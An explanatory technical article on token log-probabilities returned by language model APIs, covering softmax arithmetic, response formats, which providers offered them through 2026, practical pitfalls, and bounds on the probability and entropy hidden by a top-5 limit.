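# Token log-probabilities from language model APIs: what they reveal and what a top-5 limit hides

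## What a token log-probability is

A token log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to one token at one position in a text. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their replies by repeating that calculation, adding one token each time.

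Most people see only the tokens a model outputs. Some providers also give developers who use a model through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another) the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position on request, often the top five or twenty. Outsiders without the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, cannot rerun the calculation, so these log-probabilities are the most direct view they have of what the model might have written instead. Developers can use them to measure how close the second most likely token came to the first, or how much a change of wording shifted its probability.

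### Tokens and the vocabulary

Before a model makes a prediction, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words always misses some. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the example of a sentence about the Milky Way, in which a word-level tokenizer has no entry for "Milky" and replaces it with a marker for "unknown". Single characters avoid that problem, but they split every text into several times as many pieces.

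Modern models use pieces in between. The University of Washington's *Tokenization*, another set of course slides, describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5, a recent model, has about 248,320 entries, according to the online teaching chapter *Tokenization*.

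Tokens do not always correspond to words. A leading space is usually part of the token, so " the" and "the" are different tokens. In OpenAI's notebook *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a news headline, and the two most likely tokens both print as "Technology", one with a log-probability of 0.0 and the other with −18.75. They presumably differ by a space that isn't visible in the printout. In another example from the notebook, a blue heart emoji spans two tokens, with three bytes in the first and one in the second. Neither token is a readable character by itself, which is why the API also returns the raw bytes.

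### Logits and the softmax

At each position, the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes the last step of this computation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, which it multiplies by a matrix with one row per token. Each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row.

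A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1, so they form the next-token distribution.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a toy example with four candidate next words in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and their sum is about 7.49. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

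A token's probability depends on every logit because all tokens share the same denominator. If the logit of "the" rose, the probability of "all" would fall, even though the logit of "all" had not changed. Adding the same constant to all four logits would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leave every probability unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

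### Taking the logarithm

The logarithm of the softmax has a simple form:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, their log-odds, equals the difference between their logits. In the toy case, "all" is 0.3 higher than "the" on both scales.

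A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and a less likely token has a negative log-probability. Each drop of about 0.69 halves the probability, and each drop of about 2.3 divides it by ten. Applying the exponential function to a log-probability gives the probability.

An invented example will serve from here on. A user asks a model to continue the words "The weather tomorrow will be", and the API returns the five most probable next tokens:

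| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Converted back with exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| " sunny" | 0.62 | −0.478 | 0.6200 |
| " cloudy" | 0.21 | −1.561 | 0.2099 |
| " warm" | 0.08 | −2.526 | 0.0800 |
| " cold" | 0.03 | −3.507 | 0.0300 |
| " rainy" | 0.015 | −4.200 | 0.0150 |

The API returns only tokens and their log-probabilities, from which the reader can calculate other quantities. The log-odds of " sunny" over " cloudy" are −0.478 − (−1.561) = 1.083, and exp(1.083) is about 2.95, so " sunny" is nearly three times as probable. The five probabilities add up to 0.955, and the remaining 0.045, the missing mass, belongs to tokens outside the list. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that normalised log-probabilities give this remainder exactly, whereas raw logits for the same five tokens would not.

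None of these figures is a weather forecast. They describe which token comes next in a piece of text.

### What the API returns

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, sets out one common format. For every token in the reply, the response holds the token's text, its bytes, its log-probability and a list of the most likely tokens at that position. If the model had written " cloudy" in the example, the entry would look like this, with the bytes of the alternatives left out:

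```
{
  "token": " cloudy",
  "bytes": [32, 99, 108, 111, 117, 100, 121],
  "logprob": -1.561,
  "top_logprobs": [
    {"token": " sunny",  "logprob": -0.478},
    {"token": " cloudy", "logprob": -1.561},
    {"token": " warm",   "logprob": -2.526},
    {"token": " cold",   "logprob": -3.507},
    {"token": " rainy",  "logprob": -4.200}
  ]
}
```

The reply contains " cloudy" even though " sunny" was three times as likely, because the model supplies the distribution and a separate step picks a token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, this tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the example, a random draw would pick a token other than " sunny" 38% of the time.

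Most systems also divide every logit by a number called the temperature before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens. At 0.5, the probability ratio of " sunny" to " cloudy" would rise from 2.95 to about 8.7. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at a temperature of exactly 1. Under that definition, the list describes the model's unadjusted distribution, whatever temperature the user sets for the draw.

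The sampled token can also fall outside the list. With a missing mass of 0.045 and a temperature of 1, that would happen about once in 22 draws. Google's format allows for this by storing the chosen tokens separately from the top candidates, and Google Cloud's *Class LogprobsResult* warns that the chosen tokens "may or may not be" among them. OpenAI also gives the sampled token its own entry, but its reference page specifies a value of −9999.0 instead of the real log-probability when the token is not among the twenty most likely. Exponentiating that value gives a probability of zero, even though the model sampled the token.

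A top-k list only reports on the distribution, whereas top-k sampling, despite the similar name, changes it. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, the system gives every token outside the top k a logit of minus infinity and applies the softmax to the rest. With k = 5, the probability of " sunny" would rise from 0.62 to 0.62 / 0.955, or about 0.65, and no token outside the five could appear.

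### From one token to a whole sequence

Replies run to more than one token, and the probability of a sequence comes from the chain rule. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, the probability of tokens w_1 to w_n is a product in which each factor is conditional on everything before it:

P(w_1, …, w_n) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_n | w_1, …, w_{n−1})

In a model's reply, every factor is also conditional on the prompt. Suppose the model gives " sunny" a probability of 0.62, " and" 0.30 after " sunny", and " warm" 0.45 after " sunny and". The probability that the reply begins " sunny and warm" is 0.62 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.0837. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: −0.478 − 1.204 − 0.799 = −2.481, and exp(−2.481) is again about 0.084.

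Logarithms become close to necessary for long texts, because the product of many probabilities is soon too small for a computer to store. The smallest positive value of an ordinary double-precision number is about 10^−308, according to notes from the University of Notre Dame. A text whose tokens averaged a probability of one half would reach that limit after roughly a thousand tokens, or a couple of pages of English. Its log-probability would then be about −709, which any computer can store easily.

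In the emoji example from OpenAI's notebook, the model wrote "Here is the blue heart emoji and its name:", followed by the emoji and the words "Blue Heart", fourteen tokens in all. Most of the tokens had probabilities above 99%, and the least certain, a colon with two line breaks, had 89.3%. The fourteen log-probabilities add up to about −0.326, which corresponds to a joint probability of 72.19%. The reply therefore had more than a one in four chance of coming out differently, even though nearly every token was close to certain.

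Each list of log-probabilities applies only to the exact context that produced it, because the chain rule conditions each token on everything before it. That context includes the prompt, the tokens already generated and any system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text). Users often cannot see the system prompt, but it still shifts the probabilities.

Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model might well give high probabilities to "Charles" as the first token of the answer and "Darwin" as the second. The probability of "Darwin" reveals little about the model's confidence in the author, because "Charles" has already ruled out most other candidates. Any doubt about the author would appear in the probability of "Charles".

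In another example from OpenAI's notebook, a model is told to act as autocomplete and given the fragment "My least favorite TV". The obvious next token, "show", gets a probability of only 56%. Nearly all the rest, 44%, goes to "My", which would restart the sentence. The model's uncertainty is mostly about whether to continue the fragment or repeat it from the start, so the 56% doesn't measure how well it knows the phrase.

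### One list compared with many samples

Someone without access to log-probabilities could estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each first token appears, but this is slow. With n independent draws at temperature 1, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For " sunny", a hundred requests give a standard error of about 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,400. Rare tokens are harder to estimate because they may not appear. " rainy", with a probability of 0.015, has a 22% chance of never appearing in a hundred draws.

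A list supplies all five figures in one request, and it can include tokens that sampling would almost never produce. In the sample response on OpenAI's reference page, the model replies "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and the second most likely token at the position of the word "I" has a log-probability of −13.6, or about one chance in 800,000. Sampling would take hundreds of thousands of requests to produce that token once.

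*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) used token probabilities to get numerical answers between 0 and 100 from OpenAI's models. After checking that each number was a single token, it took the most likely number among the top twenty tokens. The paper describes this as "richer probability information with a single API call". If none of the twenty tokens was a number, the method recorded −1.

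Log-probabilities are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probability of a given token fluctuated around an average. They attribute such variation to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software. They still consider log-probabilities denser in information than sampled tokens, and the arithmetic above supports this for a single position.

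Sampling has two advantages over the list. It can produce tokens that the list omits. In the weather example, a hundred draws would include four or five such tokens on average, and the user would see which ones they were. Sampling also shows complete replies. If the model writes " sunny", the next list covers only tokens that may follow " sunny". To see how the sentence would continue after " cloudy", the user has to sample again until " cloudy" comes up, or add the word to the prompt and request a new list.

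## Getting log-probabilities from an API and checking them

Whether an outsider can get such a list depends on the model and the company serving it, and access has changed several times since 2023. The table gives the largest number of tokens per position that each service returned at the date shown. Chauvin and colleagues measured the 2025 figures for xAI, DeepSeek and the hosts of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The other figures come mostly from company documents and developers' own tests.

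| Service | Models | Most tokens per position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 series | 20 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | none | early 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 1 to 20, with errors | early 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | none | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20, through Vertex AI | August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.x | none | August 2026 |
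| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | unconfirmed | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | all Claude models | none | 2026 |
| xAI | all models on OpenRouter | 8 | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 2025 |
| Mistral | open-weight models on other companies' servers | depends on the host | 2025 |
| Azure, Fireworks | models they host | 5 | 2025 |
| Chutes, Lambda, Nebius and similar hosts | open-weight models | 20 | 2025 |
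| vLLM on the user's own machines | open-weight models | 20 by default, up to the whole vocabulary | V1 engine |

The Mistral row says nothing about Mistral's own API. Chauvin and colleagues tracked endpoints from ten providers, and Mistral was not among them.

The same paper has the only broad count of API endpoints that return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. They sent the letter "x" to each of the 813 endpoints, asked for a single token in reply, and got an answer from 710. When they repeated the request with log-probabilities switched on, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23% of the 710.

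That figure counts endpoints, so an open-weight model that ten companies serve counts ten times. It also predates the withdrawals of 2026. It is a poor guide to how many of the most-used models return log-probabilities today.

### From five tokens to twenty

OpenAI's older completions interface, which continued text instead of answering a chat message, returned log-probabilities for at most five tokens per position. OpenAI kept that limit when it added log-probabilities to its chat interface, and in its December 2023 notebook `top_logprobs` ranges from 0 to 5. It later raised the limit to twenty, and a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that requesting twenty works on GPT-4.1 nano.

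The API endpoint sets the limit, not the model. In 2025, Microsoft's cloud service Azure still returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens from OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own API returned the top twenty.

Google was slower to offer the feature. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, one early user hit a daily cap after three requests, and another got an error from every Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 model they tried. On 16 July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the official launch of log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Users could ask for 1 to 20 alternatives per position.

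### The withdrawals

In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash began rejecting requests for log-probabilities on the Gemini API, Google's simpler interface for developers. Several people in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the same code had worked the day before, and none of them had seen an announcement. One found that Vertex AI still returned the values. Another, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, called access "very, very inconsistent".

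Vertex AI also stopped returning log-probabilities in the spring of 2026, at least for newer models. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* records that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro used to return them, then began returning an error. One person added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped too. If so, the interruption was temporary, because the developer J_Kvt found 2.5 Flash returning them in August. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing values were a bug or a decision. The reply on Google's forum was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was "WAI" ("working as intended").

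It is unclear whether Gemini 4 supports log-probabilities. Google released Gemini 4 Argon for general use on 13 October 2026. Its entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* covers token limits, thinking levels and video features but does not mention log-probabilities. The forum reply concerned only the 3.x models. Google Cloud's general reference page for request settings, *GenerationConfig*, still defines the two log-probability fields, but this is weak evidence because a model can reject a field that the reference defines. Support looks unlikely after the 3.x decision, but a single request would be enough to check.

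Older Gemini models may not be a lasting alternative. A 2026 notice in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* set 16 October as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Google models* still listed all three as generally available on 9 November, so Google seems to have postponed the date. A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the log-probability fields.

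OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, lists `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` and temperature among the unsupported parameters and tells developers to leave them out. But OpenAI's general reference for the same interface, *Create a model response*, still offered log-probabilities as an option in October. Developers therefore have to check the guide for the particular model or try requesting them.

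Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities, according to an article that the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted in 2026. The article links such restrictions to the fear that competitors will train imitation models on the output.

### Which GPT-5 models returned them

The same article claims that OpenAI "no longer provides any logprobs for GPT 5 models", but in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer ran the same series of requests on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4, and all four returned log-probabilities.

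The conflict comes from treating the GPT-5 family as one model. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps, mostly hidden from the user, before it answers. Developers could not switch this off in the original version, and the API rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". From GPT-5.1 onwards, developers could set the reasoning effort to "none", and the API then returned log-probabilities for the answer. The article's claim is true of the original GPT-5 models but not of these four successors.

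According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a chat variant of GPT-5 that did not reason also returned no log-probabilities, so reasoning does not explain every case where they are unavailable.

Support was inconsistent even on the later models. In the tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. The other three returned one alternative but gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for twenty, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This method appears not to work on GPT-6.2, since OpenAI tells developers who use "none" to change to "low".

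### Making sure the list arrives

A request for five alternatives looks like this in OpenAI's Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14",
  "input": "The weather tomorrow will be",
  "top_logprobs": 5,
  "include": ["message.output_text.logprobs"]
}
```

The last two lines are both needed. When the developer who tested the four GPT-5 models left out the `include` line, the replies contained no log-probabilities. Another developer in the thread used `include` alone, and the API returned a value for each sampled token but an empty list of alternatives. Neither omission caused an error, so a program that only checks for errors would miss the problem.

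The parameter names also differ between companies. In OpenAI's older chat interface, `logprobs` turns log-probabilities on or off and `top_logprobs` sets the number of alternatives. Google's interface uses `responseLogprobs` as the switch and `logprobs` for the number. Google also offers an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but it rejected the field when Jiri_Podivin tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash (*OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*). According to the documentation of Pydantic, whose Python tools connect programs to several providers, Google's log-probabilities work only on Vertex AI and only when the reply is sent all at once, not streamed.

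Structured output can also leave the log-probability list empty. This feature forces the reply into a format the developer specifies, often JSON. A developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels describes the problem in *GPT-5.1/5.2*. GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probability entries for a greeting without structured output, but none for the same greeting with it. GPT-4.1 returned entries in both cases. This gap is awkward because developers often want both features for classification.

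Tool calls, in which a model uses an outside program to do something such as search files, need a separate test. In OpenAI's documented format for the Responses API, log-probabilities belong to the text of a message. The entries for file searches and computer actions have no field for them, and neither does a refusal that arrives as its own type of content. If the model searches files or refuses instead of returning the expected text, there may be no log-probabilities to read.

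Requests for very short replies can also fail. Chauvin and colleagues had been requesting one token at a time, with log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require a minimum of 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, at least for these requests. The same requests still worked on OpenAI's own API.

The safest test uses the same request the finished program will send, including the format, tools and length limit. The program can then count the log-probability entries and stop if there are fewer of them than tokens in the reply.

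### Log-probabilities or raw logits

The next step is to check what the returned numbers measure. Hosted services usually describe theirs as log-probabilities, but on self-hosted software the operator may have chosen something else. The user guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, lists four modes: `raw_logprobs`, `processed_logprobs`, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`. The default is `raw_logprobs`.

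Apart from tiny rounding errors, a log-probability is never above 0, and the exponentials of the log-probabilities listed for one token position never add up to more than 1. The toy logits from the textbook example, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, fail both tests, because three are positive and the exponentials of all four add up to 7.49.

However, logits can pass both tests by accident. Subtracting 5 from each of the four logits would give −3.8, −4.1, −4.9 and −5.5 without changing the probabilities they represent. The exponentials of these values add up to only 0.05, so a reader who took them for log-probabilities would conclude that 95% of the probability lay outside the list, when none of it did.

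A prompt with a nearly certain next token can show whether an API returns log-probabilities or logits. That token's log-probability should be very close to 0, while its logit could be 25 or −3. Either scale works for computing log-odds between two tokens.

### Before or after the sampling settings

vLLM's "raw" modes return values from before it applies any settings that change how it picks a token. Its "processed" modes return values from after it applies temperature, limits such as top-k sampling, and rules such as a list of forbidden words. The default is raw, so the list vLLM returns does not show the probabilities it uses to draw the next token unless all those settings are neutral.

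In the weather example, at a temperature of 0.5, the raw list still gives " sunny" a probability of 0.62, whereas a processed list would give it about 0.88. Someone studying what the model predicts would usually want the raw probability, but estimating how often users will see " sunny" requires the processed one.

A user can test which kind a service returns by sending the same prompt at two temperatures. If the list changes by much more than it does between identical requests, the service calculates it after applying temperature. If the list doesn't change, the service might calculate it before applying temperature, or it might be ignoring the temperature setting. A developer in the thread on GPT-5.2 suspected that OpenAI's API ignored the setting on some newer models. Drawing a few dozen replies at each temperature helps tell the two explanations apart, since the replies should vary more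 at the higher temperature if the setting works.

Users can run a similar test with logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to one token's logit, if the service supports it. Suppose a user adds 2 to the logit of " cloudy". If the service calculates the listed probabilities after applying the bias, " cloudy" would rise from 0.21 to about 0.66 and " sunny" would fall from 0.62 to about 0.26. The probabilities would stay the same if the service calculates them before applying the bias.

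Repetition penalties are easier to overlook because they have no effect until a token has already appeared, so a test on the first token of a reply would miss them. A test for them needs a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, sent once with the penalty and once without.

Structured output raises the same question, since it also removes options before a token is drawn. In an example from Dong's post, Gemini must classify a restaurant review as "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral". The three log-probabilities are −0.0214, −4.8219 and −5.6293, so the probabilities add up to about 0.99. They might be expected to add up to 1 if Google had calculated them after excluding every other answer, but the missing 1% could also belong to fragments such as "Neut". Dong also presents the numbers only as an illustration. A user who needs to know can compare the lists with and without the format restriction.

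### Placeholder values

OpenAI returns −9999 as the log-probability of a sampled token outside the twenty most likely. This is harmless if a program recognises the value, but it badly distorts an average that includes it. For example, if a reply has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1, changing one token's value to −9999 lowers the average to about −50, and a good reply looks like nonsense.

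Deleting the entry is not ideal either, because it removes the least likely token and makes the reply look more probable than it was. It is better to replace the entry with the lowest log-probability in the returned list. The true value can't be higher, so the result is an upper limit. Chauvin and colleagues do the same when a token appears in some of their repeated lists but not others.

Processed values can also be minus infinity if top-k sampling has excluded the token. One such value makes any sum or average that includes it minus infinity.

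### One answer, several tokens

A list ranks tokens, while most users care about answers. "Yes", "yes" and " yes" mean the same thing to a reader and are three separate entries to the model. Suppose the list for a yes-or-no question looks like this:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.41 |
| "Yes" | 0.38 |
| " yes" | 0.09 |
| "yes" | 0.07 |

The most likely token is "No", but the three forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.54. A program that reads only the top entry would report the wrong preference. To get the total, the program has to add the probabilities before taking any logarithm, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

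The effect is much smaller in OpenAI's notebook. After "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad", the word "because" appears twice among the three most likely tokens, at 96.61% and 0.65%, for a total of 97.26%.

Fragments of labels are harder to interpret. When the notebook's model classifies a headline about a mayor, its second most likely token is "Polit", which could become "Politics" or "Political". The list at that position doesn't show which, so the user would have to look at the tokens that follow. The ambiguity hardly matters here, because "Polit" has a log-probability of −16. If labels often split into pieces, it is simpler to replace them with single-token labels that start differently from one another, and to tell the model exactly how to write them.

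### Why identical requests give different values

The last check is to send the same request several times. Small differences are normal, even at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed seed (a number that makes the random draws repeatable). Google describes output with a seed as "mostly deterministic". A seed controls which token the system draws from the probabilities but doesn't affect the arithmetic that produces them.

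That arithmetic involves adding long series of numbers, and computers round after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Models use less precise formats and perform billions of such operations, so the differences can grow large enough to see.

The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, whose work Chauvin and colleagues cite, traced run-to-run variation on a single processor to the size of this batch, which varies with how many people are using the service. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the result for one user's prompt. To recreate this effect on their own machines, Chauvin and colleagues mixed 16 test prompts with 48 random ones and reshuffled them for every run.

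Hardware and software add to the variation. A provider may send two consecutive requests to different processors, which may divide up the same calculation differently. In the thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a developer ran the same model in vLLM and in Hugging Face's software and found relative differences of up to about 1%. They suspected the two programs either used different low-level code or processed the text in a different order.

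Rounding can also make log-probabilities differ by fixed steps. In OpenAI's notebook, the gaps between the log-probabilities printed for any one position are all multiples of 0.125. After "My least favorite TV", "show" has −0.577 and "My" has −0.827, a gap of 0.25. At the next word, "is" and "My" tie at 49.25%. The server probably stored the logits in a format with few significant digits. One step of 0.125 changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 13%, so the tied tokens may have had slightly different logits that rounded to the same number.

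Averaging repeated calls reduces random error. If a token's log-probability typically fluctuates by 0.05 and the calls are independent, the average of ten calls fluctuates by about 0.016, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. Chauvin and colleagues use such averages in a statistical test for whether a model has changed.

Ten calls sent within the same second may run on the same machine under the same load, so their errors may be similar. Averaging works better when the calls are spread over several hours. But it can't correct an error that every call shares, such as rounding that always goes the same way.

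### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before the answer, so the answer's log-probability is conditional on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. If the reasoning changes between calls, the log-probability can be very different, even without rounding differences.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question. In 70% of its attempts, the reasoning favours yes, and the model then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, the reasoning favours no, and "Yes" gets 0.02. Each call returns either 0.99 or 0.02. The probability that the model answers "Yes" to this prompt is neither of these. It is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

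P(answer | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

Here r stands for one possible line of reasoning. In the example, the sum is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. You can't estimate this figure from a single call, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. A high probability at that point shows that the answer fits the reasoning, but the model might still reach a different answer on another call.

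A user can estimate the overall probability by repeating the whole request, including the reasoning, and averaging the probabilities rather than the log-probabilities. In the example, averaging the log-probabilities and converting back would give about 0.31 instead of 0.70, because the logarithm gives the unlikely cases too much weight. When the values differ only by rounding noise, they are so close that both methods give almost the same result.

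Users can't avoid the problem by holding the reasoning fixed. According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI show only summaries of their own models' reasoning, and none of the major providers lets developers supply their own reasoning. When Gemini thinks before answering, the probabilities of its answer describe only what it was likely to write after it had finished thinking, although Dong presents log-probabilities as a view into its reasoning.

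Switching off reasoning, as developers did with GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, makes the log-probabilities easier to interpret because no hidden text comes between the prompt and the answer. But these log-probabilities apply to answers given without reasoning, and the model may answer the same question differently with reasoning on.

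## What a list of five tokens leaves out

If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a top-5 list omits 199,995 of them. The list still limits their probabilities, because all the probabilities add up to 1 and no omitted token can be more likely than the fifth one listed. At some positions these limits are so tight that the omitted tokens hardly matter, but at others they allow a wide range of probabilities.

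### The most an unlisted token can have

The missing mass, 1 minus the listed total, is 0.045 in the weather example. Suppose a user wants to know about " windy", which isn't in the list. Its probability can't exceed 0.015, or it would have taken fifth place from " rainy". It also can't exceed the missing mass, because it is part of it. The smaller of the two is the limit:

p_unlisted ≤ min(p_5, m)

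Here p_5 is the fifth listed probability and m is the missing mass. The limit in the example is 0.015, but it would have been 0.004 if the missing mass had been only 0.004.

The same figures show that at least three tokens share the missing mass, since two tokens at 0.015 would account for only 0.030.

A weaker limit applies to any top-5 list, even before the user sees it. An unlisted token can't have a probability above 1/6, or about 17%, because the five listed tokens are each at least as probable and the six probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For a top-20 list, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

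### The range of possible entropies

Many uses of log-probabilities need a single number for how uncertain the model was at a position. The usual choice is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For 200,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats.

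The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a top-5 list supplies only part of it. The five weather tokens contribute 0.296 + 0.328 + 0.202 + 0.105 + 0.063 = 0.994 nats. The rest depends on how the remaining 0.045 of probability splits among the unlisted tokens.

Entropy is lowest when as few tokens as possible share that amount. None of them can exceed 0.015, so the fewest possible is three, at 0.015 each. Each contributes −0.015 × ln 0.015 = 0.063 nats, so the total is 0.994 + 3 × 0.063 = 1.183 nats.

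Entropy is highest when all 199,995 unlisted tokens have the same probability, about 0.000000225 each. The negative logarithm of that number is 15.31, so the unlisted tokens together contribute 0.045 × 15.31 = 0.689 nats, and the total entropy is 1.683 nats.

The true entropy therefore lies between about 1.18 and 1.68 nats. Taking the exponential shows that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 3.3 to 5.4 equally likely tokens.

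Neither end of the range is realistic. A model is unlikely to divide all the remaining probability among just three more tokens, or to give " windy" the same probability as a fragment of computer code. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting machine-written text, estimates the missing probabilities by assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution. In the simplest version, each token after the last listed one has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before it. For the weather list that fraction has to be 0.75, because 0.015 × (0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 0.045. The sixth token would then have a probability of about 0.011, and the entropy would be 1.24 nats. The other two versions use a curve based on Zipf's law, which describes how quickly word frequencies fall with rank, and a small neural network trained to predict the missing values. The user can't check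 any of these estimates against the list, because all three versions reproduce the five known values exactly.

*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT-4o has read from images, treats the whole missing mass as one extra token. This gives an entropy of 1.13 nats for the weather list. The paper correctly describes the result as a lower bound, but a higher lower bound is possible. A single token with a probability of 0.045 would have come fourth in the list, so the missing mass must be split among more than one token. The paper reports that five or ten tokens often make the gap negligible, which is plausible for its task because a model copying text from an image usually has only one sensible next token.

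*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) derives a much tighter upper bound. Its system samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, so the bound spreads the missing probability over the 45 tokens outside the top five. The entropy in the weather example would then be at most 1.31 nats. However, raw log-probabilities don't reflect the sampling limit, so the upper bound for them is still 1.68 nats.

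| Treatment of the missing 0.045 | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.99 |
| Renormalise the five values to sum to 1 | 1.00 |
| Count it as one token | 1.13 |
| Three tokens at 0.015 (lowest possible) | 1.18 |
| Steady decay by a factor of 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 45 equally likely tokens | 1.31 |
| 199,995 equally likely tokens (highest possible) | 1.68 |

The first three rows are impossible values for this list, although all three methods are in use.

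### A limit on rank, not on probability

A top-5 limit cuts the distribution at the fifth rank, however probable or improbable the fifth token is. Two invented lists show how much this matters:

| Rank | "The capital of France is" | Probability | "She opened the box and found a" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " Paris" | 0.99900 | " small" | 0.09 |
| 2 | " the" | 0.00060 | " letter" | 0.07 |
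| 3 | " a" | 0.00020 | " note" | 0.04 |
| 4 | " located" | 0.00005 | " ring" | 0.03 |
| 5 | " one" | 0.00001 | " key" | 0.02 |
| | Missing mass | 0.00014 | Missing mass | 0.75 |

The first list includes a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while the second leaves out a token with a probability of 1%, which is a thousand times as likely. At least 38 unlisted tokens share the missing probability in the second list, since each can have at most 0.02 and 37 of them would account for only 0.74.

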